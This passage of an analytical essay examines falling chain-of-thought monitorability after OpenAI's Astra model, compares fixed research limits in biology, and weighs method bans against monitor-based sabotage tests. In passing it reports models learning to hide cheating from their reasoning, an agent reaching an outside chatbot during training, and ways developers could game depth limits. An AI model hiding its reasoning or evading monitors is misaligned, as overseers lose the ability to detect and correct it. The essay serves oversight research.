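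Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs an AI standards nonprofit, commented on the report before OpenAI replied. Adler wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Adler also hoped the report was mistaken.

The charge is hard to assess because the red line was never written down as a rule. OpenAI had said it would not supervise the reasoning, and adding loops to a network doesn't break that promise. But Korbak and colleagues had named new architectures as a threat to readable reasoning, and The Information noted that their paper cited the same research on unwritten reasoning that reportedly inspired Astra's design. Adler was defending a shared understanding among safety researchers, which OpenAI could go against without breaking its own rule.

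Many critics worried more about other companies than about Astra. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that they feared OpenAI would make the technique seem normal and that rivals would copy and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Recurrent depth can make a model considerably cheaper to run, so rivals have a commercial reason to adopt it whatever OpenAI does. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct the break-in at Hugging Face.

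Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared, warning against "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". The one technical detail he gave was that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning readable.

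If the figure is right, Astra can do at most about twice as many sequential steps as GPT-4 between written tokens. Few people would have said that an ordinary transformer with twice as many layers broke the rule protecting readable reasoning.

The figure reassured some of the people who had been most alarmed. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the report "very bad if true", but described Pachocki's clarification as great news. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but feared that the number of loops would gradually grow large. He called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and said losing it would be "a major tragedy".

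Outsiders couldn't check Pachocki's reply, because OpenAI has published neither model's depth. The reply also covered only OpenAI's current models, with no promise about later ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and asked for an industry-wide standard, since other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Korbak wanted the leading companies to commit never to train a large recurrent model, and Jasmine Wang also called for a joint commitment by several companies.

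As in the repeated games, a rival that wrongly believed OpenAI had switched to hidden reasoning might have dropped its own restraint. Pachocki was trying to prevent this, and a quick denial was probably the best way available to do so. The denial would have worked better if someone outside OpenAI had been able to confirm it.

OpenAI and The Information disagreed about less than their argument suggested. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputed The Information's report and said it hadn't intended Astra to write out less of its reasoning. The reporter, Amir Efrati, replied that the article had already described Astra as monitorable and was about what might follow. The two sides still disagreed about how much the new design had contributed to the change in Astra.

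### Why did monitorability fall?

OpenAI found that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Korbak said OpenAI believed this came from a jump in intelligence, not from direct pressure on the reasoning or changes in architecture. As evidence, he reported that over several generations, models' control over their written reasoning had risen along with their ability to solve problems without writing.

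*astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline but argues that something else must have contributed. UK AISI had measured how hard competition mathematics problems could be before a model solved only half of them without writing any reasoning. A person would need 3.6 minutes for a problem at GPT-5.6 Sol's limit and 30.9 minutes for one at Astra's. The post estimates that Astra's general ability would have put its limit between 5 and 9 minutes. On that estimate, general ability accounts for an increase of 1.4 to 2.5 times and leaves a further factor of 3.4 to 6.2 unexplained.

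That calculation is less reliable than it looks. The range of 5 to 9 minutes is one writer's guess. UK AISI warned that it had little time for the tests and that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its score. UK AISI also made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, so independent researchers can't easily repeat the measurement.

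Korbak also reported that Astra's control over its written reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. OpenAI's research in March had found that this stage of training reduced a model's control. Some change in the training or the model must have reversed the effect. Greater intelligence is only one possible cause. Others include accidental pressure on the reasoning, new training data and the looped layers.

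Pachocki was also a senior author of the November study in which OpenAI linked some architectural changes to better unwritten reasoning. The finding is compatible with what Pachocki said in September, because a modest amount of looping may have had only a modest effect on Astra. But it means OpenAI can't dismiss architecture as a cause in general.

OpenAI could partly answer the question by training two smaller models that differ only in whether their layers loop, and comparing how much each can do without writing out its reasoning. The result might not carry over exactly to a model of Astra's size, but it would be better evidence than a trend line.

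If looped layers or an accident in training caused most of the decline, a developer can reverse it by changing its methods, and a rule on training methods could prevent it from happening again. If intelligence itself is the cause, as OpenAI suggests, a developer could follow every proposed rule about rewards and architecture and still lose readable reasoning as its models improve. The post therefore calls OpenAI's explanation the worst case and expresses hope that it is wrong.

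### Why the rule protects less than before

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gave three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on monitoring the chain of thought, none of which involves recurrent depth.

First, reasoning no longer stays in one private place. A model like o1-preview mostly thought and then answered, while newer models reason as they use tools and exchange messages with people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges because a message from one agent to another might leak private data or pass on a harmful instruction. But the message may also contain part of the plan. A developer that rewards or penalises such a message is training on some of the model's reasoning, even if it never touches the section labelled as reasoning. Suppose a model once did 90 percent of its planning in private and now does 40 percent there and the rest in messages. The rule would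 still forbid supervision of the private part, but that part would contain less than half of the planning.

Pachocki's second reason is that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. The rule removes a direct reward for hiding something, but a model may still be able to hide it, and something else may lead it to do so. This limitation mattered little while models had little control over what they wrote.

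The third reason is better pretraining, which lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, and the rule has no effect on unwritten reasoning.

Pachocki didn't conclude that OpenAI should give up the rule. The essay proposes studying how different training objectives interact, and combining written reasoning with monitors that examine the network's internal activity. Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Pachocki, the chief scientist of a leading developer, takes the unusual position that the rule's decline is a reason to slow down, when a company under pressure might have used it to justify dropping the rule.

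Not everyone at OpenAI values the rule so highly. Joshua Achiam argued that the chain of thought was always too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop, and that the industry shouldn't make its legibility a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that "things will break eventually" is a poor reason to break them early, when they are still useful and nothing can replace them. Shavit's argument is stronger for present training, because a method that works for another year may catch serious problems in that year. Achiam's warning applies more to planning, since a company that expects to lose its main way of monitoring needs a replacement ready before that happens.

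### The undefined limit

OpenAI responded to the decline with a new promise in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". It made an exception if it finds "new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning evidence that a model's good behaviour in training carries over to unfamiliar situations.

The promise resembles a result rule, but OpenAI didn't specify a test or a passing score. It also didn't say what it would do if the limit were reached. "Not accept" could mean that OpenAI would stop training, withhold a release or merely add another safeguard.

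Even a precise limit would constrain little without a fixed starting point. Suppose OpenAI allowed each new model's monitorability score to be up to 5 percent lower than the previous model's. After ten models, the score could fall to about 60 percent of the original (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If OpenAI set a permanent floor at 90 percent of Astra's score, the third 5 percent decline would break the rule (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). The word "further" suggests that OpenAI is measuring from Astra and has already accepted the decline up to that point.

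Whether the rule has held also depends on the choice of monitor. OpenAI tested some monitors that saw only Astra's reasoning and others that also saw its actions, and the monitors it uses in practice see both. OpenAI promised to limit the decline of "monitoring", a term that could include improvements to the monitor. A model's reasoning could then become much less informative without reaching the limit, if OpenAI got better at watching what the model does. That may be sensible for catching harmful actions, but it is less satisfactory for finding out why a model acted or whether it was really trying in a safety test.

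The exception is reasonable in principle. Developers monitor models partly to find out whether their good behaviour extends beyond training, and it would be wasteful to insist on the old method if a better one existed. But OpenAI would decide whether the new evidence was good enough, and some of its current evidence depends on the readability of its models' reasoning, which is declining. As *astra is hard to monitor* points out, OpenAI supported parts of its case for Astra's good alignment by reading Astra's chain of thought. If reasoning becomes less informative, a clean-looking chain of thought becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour. Unless OpenAI finds new evidence that doesn't depend on readable reasoning, the exception could excuse the decline that the promise is meant to prevent.

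OpenAI had some reason to be vague. Its researchers were still looking for the cause of the decline, and Anthropic had abandoned its sixfold safety buffer, a precise number that the science couldn't support. But the system card warned that a few more declines like this one could soon leave OpenAI with "significantly reduced confidence" in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Since OpenAI may soon need a limit, it has little time left to choose one before it knows which model the limit would stop.

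OpenAI does have selfish reasons to choose a strict one. An agent is harder to sell if the company can't supervise it, and Micah Carroll of OpenAI expected monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon. The Stack, a technology news site, suggested that the decline might also trouble European customers, since EU law requires high-risk systems to keep logs for human monitoring. But satisfying customers and regulators may take less monitoring than detecting a rare and dangerous failure.

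### After the Astra dispute

That September, OpenAI's statements suggested that a clearer standard was coming. Pachocki told reporters that the company had been discussing "potential concrete standards" with outside organisations. Korbak wrote that OpenAI believed a certain level of monitorability was necessary and would soon share more of its thinking. The system card's change log lists six revisions between September 9 and 29, including new appendices for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but none of the six entries mentions the limit.

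The lack of a limit matters more after the November study of what affects monitorability. In it, OpenAI called monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, which it now wants before it continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The study also predicted that monitorability would keep falling, so OpenAI expects a main part of its case for continuing to train to weaken with each generation. Without a limit, the people who review a safety case have no agreed point at which monitorability is too low.

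The decline also seems to extend beyond one model. In May 2026, UK AISI warned that oversight was likely to erode without intervention. The weakening that Taylor and colleagues reported in December came from the institute's pre-release tests of leading models. This gives some support to OpenAI's view that Astra's architecture isn't the main cause, although it can't show how much looping contributed in Astra's case.

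OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described preserving monitorability as a core research goal, but it also stressed the need to check a model's alignment by means other than its chain of thought. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic were both discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring, according to draganover. OpenAI's exception could allow such a move if the new methods show how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. The move could also be a way of abandoning readable reasoning because keeping it had become too burdensome. Until OpenAI says where the limit is and what evidence would justify passing it, people outside the company will find it hard to tell which is happening.

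## Have research limits fixed in advance held in other fields?

Biologists have at least twice accepted a limit that barely restricted their research at the time, then had to decide whether to keep it when it blocked work they wanted to do. Since 1990, British law has forbidden researchers to grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. American controls on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) began with a voluntary halt in 1974 and were mostly gone by 1982.

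### A limit that anyone could count

A US government report proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979, but the United States never made it law, according to *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*. Britain did, after the philosopher Mary Warnock led a government inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) traced the key decision to a meeting on 9 November 1983. The inquiry's sixteen members based the limit on the primitive streak, a line that appears in the embryo at around 14 days.

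Warnock wanted a fixed period because people can disagree about whether an embryo has reached a stage of development, according to the Science Museum's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab*. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock's explanation that "everyone can count up to 14" and that everyone can keep records. The inquiry's 1984 report recommended making it a crime to exceed the limit.

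Under Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, researchers may not keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The streak is legally presumed to have appeared by the end of day 14, not counting time in storage. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, points out that the legal limit is strictly the appearance of the streak. The day count makes that limit enforceable, because a researcher can't keep an embryo longer by arguing that it is developing slowly.

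Scientists have followed the 14-day limit on human embryo research even in countries with no law on the subject. For most of its history, though, the limit did not restrict their work, because nobody knew how to keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days, as *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (Greely, 2022) notes. Many people also see the limit as a compromise that allowed embryo research to go ahead at all when opposition to it was strong, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *The 14 day limit should be extended to 28 days*. An AI developer that gives up a training method gets no such definite benefit in return.

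### What happened when embryos reached the limit

In 2016, researchers grew human embryos for up to 13 days. BioNews' *The 14 day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* reports that some commentators soon asked whether the law should allow longer. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* quotes Greely, a law professor, who wrote that year that he could see no politically acceptable line after 14 days. By 2022 he had found one, at four or five weeks. He based it mainly on when researchers most need laboratory embryos, since miscarried or aborted embryos of that age are very hard to obtain.

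In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence laboratories worldwide, removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. It called for public discussion and said a special review could consider each project where the public supported such work and local law allowed it. The society could not change national laws, so British researchers still had to stop at 14 days.

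In 2024 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates embryo research in Britain, recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, accepted that scientific possibility was "not of course a sufficient reason to change the law", because ethics and public opinion also mattered. In its July papers, the HFEA (2026) noted two government bills of interest, one on patient records and the other on regulators, but described neither as a way to change the limit.

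On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a maximum of 30 days. The longer limit would let researchers study the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Researchers would have to justify a time limit for each project going beyond 14 days, and the HFEA would enforce it as a licence condition. Ten years after researchers came within a day of the 14-day limit, it still applies because Parliament has not acted on the recommendation.

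The new evidence in this debate is mostly about what the rule prevents researchers from learning. The law requires them to destroy embryos at 14 days, and they expect that studying later embryos would teach them about miscarriage and developmental disorders. Supporters of a longer limit don't generally claim to have discovered that Warnock's inquiry was wrong about the embryo itself. The Nuffield Council's public consultation does provide evidence about what people will accept.

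Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, is suspicious of this reasoning. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she pointed out that the scientists who promise these benefits also stand to gain most directly from the change. She doubted that the rule was ever a moral constraint, since it forbade something nobody could do. If she is right, the rule's first 26 years show very little about whether people keep promises that require them to give something up.

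The last ten years are better evidence. The law has mattered most in that time, because neither a laboratory nor the regulator can change the limit. The work also needs rare skills and donated embryos, and it offers no obvious product to sell, so researchers have had less reason to evade the rule than a company competing for customers would.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The limits on recombinant DNA grew out of an experiment planned at Stanford University. The biochemist Paul Berg wanted to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan and called Berg to object. Berg postponed the *E. coli* part of the work, as Fredrickson (1991) recounted in *Asilomar and Recombinant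 DNA*.

By 1973 other scientists had a much easier way to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

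The request was narrow. Berg's group asked scientists only to take care when inserting other animal genes into bacteria, although this work had the clearest commercial promise. The group also proposed an international meeting for early 1975, so scientists could expect the halt to be short. Every laboratory observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

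Smaller agreements had worked less well. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had approved a plan to share certain viruses only with scientists who signed an agreement about them. According to Fredrickson, some of those scientists broke the agreement.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. On the second day, James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked what had changed in the previous six months.

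Scientists had learned little more about the danger. Two British scientists presented evidence that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, seldom passes its genes to other gut bacteria. But most of the risks were still guesses, and scientists were often afraid to do the experiments that might have settled the matter. AI developers face a similar difficulty with the rule against training on a model's reasoning.

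The scientists at Asilomar had a new way to reduce the risk. The biologist Sydney Brenner promoted the use of weakened organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory, and one group worked late into the night on a design. On the last morning a large majority agreed to resume work with safeguards, and four or five people opposed the final statement. The scientists ended the halt without evidence that the work was safe, but the safeguards were strict enough to stop some experiments.

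The NIH turned these conditions into detailed guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines assigned every type of experiment a biological containment level and a physical one, which ranged from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks and showers on the way out). At the middle biological level, EK2, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to test this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

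### How money held the rules up and wore them down

Congress never made the guidelines law. The NIH could enforce them because it paid for most of the research, and it did so in 1980 after Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without permission. The NIH penalised him through his existing grants and made it harder for him to win new ones for three years, as the ethicist LeRoy Walters recalled in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir.

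Academic publishing helped the limits hold too, because scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing how they made it. A researcher who broke the rules would have had to hide the method or risk being caught. The community was also small enough for its leading members to know one another.

But the prospect of profit was already affecting that community during the moratorium. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford applied for a patent in November 1974 on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the safety discussions. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and scientists at his university later broke the guidelines while racing to clone the gene for insulin.

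The National Library of Medicine considers the guidelines effective, while Yi sees little evidence that anyone really controlled the technology once the commercial races began. The insulin case supports Yi, because it happened at a university, where the NIH should have had the most power. The NIH had no power over companies. Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted some proposals voluntarily, and the NIH's advisory committee then had to decide whether to meet in private to protect the companies' secrets.

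### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

The guidelines stayed largely intact until the end of 1978. By then, scientists knew much more. Experts at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut bacterium. By early 1978, researchers had carried out more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and found no sign of harm to people or the environment.

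The delay came more from the procedure than from the science. The guidelines allowed amendments, but Walters thought they lacked a clear process for adopting changes promptly, so any proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. Congress was also considering its own laws. By the start of 1979, even Singer, who was among the first to urge caution, thought the NIH was moving too slowly.

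The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, made the decisions with advice from the committee, which consisted mainly of scientists until he broadened its membership in late 1978. In 1980 and 1981 several people, including some of Asilomar's organisers, proposed abolishing the committee and making the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's chair, a former congressman, relaxed the rules further but kept the committee. By about 1982 local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight. Walters estimated that this caution had delayed the research by two or three years at most.

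Scientists had real evidence that the danger was small, but they chose when to publicise it partly to prevent legislation. In September 1977, Berg was drafting a public letter on the subject with several colleagues. Berg (1977) told one of them, Daniel Nathans, that if Congress dropped its plans, "our public statement would be unnecessary". The following February, Nathans (1978) agreed that it was time to publish their views, and mentioned a new bill.

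The historian Susan Wright rejects the idea that scientific evidence alone determined the controls. Her *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016) examines their rise and fall in the United States and Britain, and she has emphasised how much scientific uncertainty remained throughout. Her objection is a good one because the reassuring evidence arrived just as the rules were becoming expensive. Nobody can tell from this history whether the NIH would have relaxed them as quickly without insulin to sell, or kept them if the evidence had been worse. The new findings did at least concern the danger itself, whereas the case for growing embryos longer rests mainly on the benefits.

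### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI safety researchers have studied the Asilomar conference because recombinant DNA technology was new and advancing quickly. Katja Grace, who wrote a case study of the conference for an AI safety institute, noted that the technology was only a few years old when the scientists met. But the NIH's main power was to withhold grants, and no public funder can punish leading AI developers that way because they pay for training with money from investors and customers.

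Biology has also come to rely more on industry funding. In 1986, American industry spent $6.2 billion on health research, slightly less than the federal government's $6.8 billion. By 1995, industry was spending $18.6 billion and the government $13.4 billion, according to figures in Fredrickson's memoir. An agency that tried to repeat the approach of 1976 in biology today would have less control over the field.

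AI also leaves much less time for deliberation. Seven months passed between Berg's letter and the vote at Asilomar, and scientists took almost four more years to relax the rules substantially. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of task AI models can complete nearly quadruples in seven months. A discussion as long as Britain's ten-year one on embryo research would end too late to help a developer decide whether to start its next training run.

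A training rule would also be harder for outsiders to check. An inspector can compare the date an embryo was created with the date the laboratory destroyed it. To check what a developer rewarded in training, an inspector would need the company's software and training records. AI companies keep these secret for commercial reasons, and unlike academic biologists, they can profit from their work without publishing their methods.

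Some scholars reject Asilomar as a model for governing any technology. Yi describes critics, including the historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut, who object that a small group of experts reduced a social question to a technical one. The organisers excluded human genetic engineering and military uses from the discussion. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who would control the technology, but did not. On this view, copying Asilomar would let AI companies choose which dangers to consider, as they already do when they write their own safety frameworks.

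The evidence that reassured biologists would also be harder to obtain for AI. Scientists could study K-12 for years, and their findings continued to apply because laboratories around the world kept using the same strain. AI developers replace their leading models every few months. A test result showing that one model is safe to train in a certain way may not hold for its successor, so developers would have to keep repeating the work biologists did before Falmouth.

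## Should a constraint name a training method or a required result?

Biologists have used both rules that name a method and rules that name a result. Under the 14-day limit, researchers have to stop growing an embryo on a fixed day, whatever it looks like. The NIH's EK2 level instead required bacteria that would almost never survive outside the laboratory. AI companies have a similar choice in how they protect readable reasoning.

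In 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, started a debate about this choice by asking how best to ban neuralese or training against a model's chain of thought. Hubinger proposed testing the finished model instead of banning either.

### Hubinger's proposal

Hubinger argued that AI companies' risk reports depend mainly on the claim that current models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. The claim holds largely because models still need to write out their plans for difficult tasks and have limited control over what they write. On this view, neuralese and training on the reasoning are dangerous almost entirely because they could make sabotage easier to hide, so a rule should require directly measuring how easily a model can hide it.

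Under the proposal, companies would agree to use a model internally only if a monitor of similar ability catches it misbehaving in a test. Researchers give the model some ordinary work along with a harmful side task, and push it to do the harmful part unnoticed. The monitor can draw on the model's written reasoning, the network's internal activity or anything else the company uses in practice. The test measures what the model could do if it tried, rather than what it would choose to do. Hubinger thought companies might begin with a joint statement or a disclosure requirement before anyone attempted a full ban.

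People who disagree about the chain of thought could both accept a constraint that names a required result. Someone who thinks interpretability (the study of a network's internal activity) will soon replace written reasoning can prove it by passing the test with a neuralese model. Someone who thinks neuralese would ruin oversight expects that model to be blocked. A developer whose model is blocked can improve its monitoring until the model passes, or undo the change that made the model harder to monitor. An OpenAI employee known as roon, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, took a similar position, calling monitorability "the invariant that must be preserved" and neuralese one of the safety community's taboos.

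Better base models need to write out less of their reasoning. The proposal also covers this danger, which no ban on techniques would. One participant in the debate noticed that Hubinger's rule would therefore cap ordinary progress unless monitoring kept up. A ban on looped layers would not limit that progress.

### What a pass mark has to specify

Hubinger considered the trickiest part to be elicitation, the effort researchers put into getting a model to do its best on a test. If they put in too little effort, a dangerous model passes. But if they train a model at length to beat the monitor, they may give it an ability it would not otherwise have acquired, and then almost any model might fail. Hubinger suggested matching the test to the developer's real training. A developer that puts some pressure on written reasoning during training would apply a similar amount during the test.

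The rule would also need a limit on false alarms, and the developer would have to run enough tests. A monitor that misses 1 percent of attempts has a 37 percent chance of catching all 100 attempts in a test set (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The developer would need about 300 tests without a miss to be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate is below 1 percent.

A worse problem is that the developer could try several versions of the test until the model passes one. If a borderline model has a 30 percent chance of passing any one version, and the results are independent, it has an 83 percent chance of passing at least one of five (1 − 0.7⁵). So the developer would have to commit to one version of the test before seeing any results, as with any other predefined constraint.

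Even a well-designed test wouldn't cover everything. One participant asked how companies could still rely on this argument after that summer's break-ins. When an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot in September, the monitoring worked but the staff were slow to respond, and a detection test would have missed that delay. The agent was also still in training, whereas Hubinger's rule applies only when a company starts to use a model.

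### The case for ruling out a method

The fullest reply came from a critic who wanted companies to promise not to train neuralese models at all. The critic thought Hubinger's rule was better than no commitment, but expected competition to weaken it. By the time a model is tested, many people have worked hard on it and the company has strong reasons to use it. If the result is unclear, people will argue about whether the elicitation was fair or whether the test resembles the model's real work. The critic expected the company to repeat this argument for every new model, with a bias towards using it.

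Hubinger's two remedies are also less attractive by then. Undoing an architecture change means repeating a very expensive training run. The critic predicted that developers would try half-measures, such as a little extra training to restore monitorability, and then argue about whether they had worked.

OpenAI's accidental grading of its models' reasoning gives this some support. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the mistake hadn't affected its monitorability score. It didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking, relying instead on less direct evidence, including a score that had stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. A developer that had promised to undo any such mistake would have had to retrain both models.

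The episode also supports Hubinger's position, because it shows that a method rule doesn't remove the need for testing. OpenAI had broken such a rule by accident, and it needed tests of the result to find out whether the breach mattered. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for making the same kind of mistake more than once.

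The critic's other main objection was that tests cover only the misbehaviour somebody has thought of. A person reading a model's reasoning may come across a problem nobody was looking for, and a score for catching known kinds of sabotage doesn't measure that benefit. OpenAI's experience with its long-horizon model fits this objection. The critic also mentioned an argument that neuralese could make models more likely to scheme, an effect that a test of the monitor wouldn't detect.

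### Will the evidence come in time?

Hubinger replied that it is easier to get a technique removed from the next training run once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring. Before then, its opponents can answer a promising result only with a suspicion. The companies' record supports this, since almost every halt in 2026 followed a visible incident.

The critic agreed that evidence would help but doubted that anyone could get it before training the model, or that it would be clear even afterwards. A new architecture might make little difference at first and only speed up a decline already under way. Suppose a monitor now catches 95 percent of sabotage attempts and the pass mark is 85 percent. The figure falls by one percentage point per generation with the old design and by three with the new one. After one generation the figures are 94 and 92, a gap that could easily be chance in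 a set of 300 tests. After three they are 92 and 86, so both designs still pass. The new design fails in the fourth generation, at 83, when the developer has spent many months or even years building everything around it.

Prototypes could provide some evidence earlier. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to study monitorability in research models as well as finished products, partly because an architecture is easier to abandon early. But a small prototype may lack the ability that makes its larger successor dangerous, so it can show that a design reduces monitorability without showing how large the reduction would be in the successor.

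The critic's argument is more convincing for architecture than for rewards. A developer can hardly change an architecture after pretraining, but it can stop rewarding or penalising the written reasoning and return to an earlier saved version of the model. This makes waiting for evidence less risky with rewards, provided the developer keeps earlier versions and tests them often.

### Can a method rule be precise?

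Participants in the debate disagreed about whether anyone could write a workable rule that names a training method. One thought terms such as "neuralese" were too vague to enforce consistently. Another pointed out that architectures allowing unlimited unwritten reasoning have an exact mathematical definition.

The first complaint fairly applies to a rule of "no unreadable reasoning". Taken literally, the rule would forbid every language model, because each pass through the layers includes calculations nobody can read. A milder version would require the chain of thought to stay in clear language. Sheffield and colleagues considered adding this to their measure of depth and tentatively decided against it. A developer can't know before training whether its model will comply, and the easiest way to comply is to train the reasoning to look like good English, which could make it less honest.

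They also discussed a stricter check, in which another model rewords the first model's reasoning as it works. If the first model still does equally well, it probably isn't relying on anything hidden in the exact wording. This check is useful, but it too can only be run after training, and it isn't clear how fully today's models would pass.

OpenAI's rule against supervising the reasoning is easier to state, but training on the final output can still affect the reasoning. In an experiment described in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output, and the model stopped mentioning it in its reasoning as well.

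### A limit on unwritten steps

A limit on depth is much more exact. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, internal vectors of size *D* and a text of *T* tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximate NLS depth as

*L*(4⌈log₂ *D*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *T*⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of size 8,192 and a text of about a million tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 20 + 17), or 5,340 steps. Running all its layers twice per token doubles this to 10,680. If the model instead fed its internal numbers back to itself for 1,000 steps, the depth would be 5.34 million.

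No open model that reasons in words has an NLS depth above 17,000, so a limit of 35,000 would permit all of them. It would also rule out any extended use of neuralese, but would barely affect modest looping. Ordinary growth wouldn't reach the limit soon. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth rises by about 22 percent a year as developers scale up standard models, so a developer would take about three and a half years to reach a limit set at twice its present depth. Doubling the number of loops would bring it to that limit immediately.

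Brown-Cohen and colleagues made this kind of limit quick to check with software that calculates an upper bound on a design's depth in seconds, while working it out by hand can take several hours. But the result depends heavily on how depth is counted. For Gemma 3 1B, the software's bound is 5,728 and their calculation by hand gives 4,490. Sheffield and colleagues, who allow more work in each step, get 1,954. A developer free to choose its method could cut its reported depth by almost two thirds without changing the model. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's, with the same method used for both.

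Some models would also score badly for no good reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a simple balancing calculation many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 steps. The calculation handles only 16 numbers at a time and contains nothing the model has learned, so a plan couldn't be hidden in it. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. An exemption would be reasonable, but somebody would have to grant it, and the next case may be harder to judge.

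Deciding how low the limit should be is harder. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites Fabien Roger's definition, under which a model still relies mainly on text if at most 100,000 consecutive steps bypass it. By Roger's count, GPT-3 takes about 400 steps per token, so a model could loop GPT-3's layers 250 times and still meet the definition. Geoffrey Irving, who had asked experts on circuit complexity about this sort of argument, called a loose limit "a fake bound" and replied that a limit has to be very low to provide much assurance.

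The same post reports experiments in which models with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without writing. If that relationship held, a rule that allowed depth to double would allow task length to grow about sixfold. The post presents the figure as uncertain and predicts that loops would add less than new layers do. Still, a limit that looks strict when measured in steps may allow a large increase in what a model can do.

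A developer could keep to a depth limit and defeat its purpose in several ways:

- It could train a model to use many loops but run it with only a few, and then raise the number when a rival gets ahead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research compared this to a dial. The limit would have to cover the greatest depth at which the model works well, not just the depth in use.
- It could limit the passes for each token while the unwritten reasoning grows over a whole answer, a possibility raised in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*.
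- It could train a model that complies on text from a much deeper one that doesn't. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to disclose this, because the shallower model might inherit some of the dangers.

The limit could also become outdated even if everyone obeys it. Astra's results without written reasoning suggest that better pretraining lets a model do more in the same number of steps. Groups of models might exchange internal numbers instead of messages, which Sheffield and colleagues concede their measure doesn't fully capture. Interpretability might also improve enough to make deep models easy to monitor, and the limit would then hold back useful designs needlessly.

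### "All else equal"

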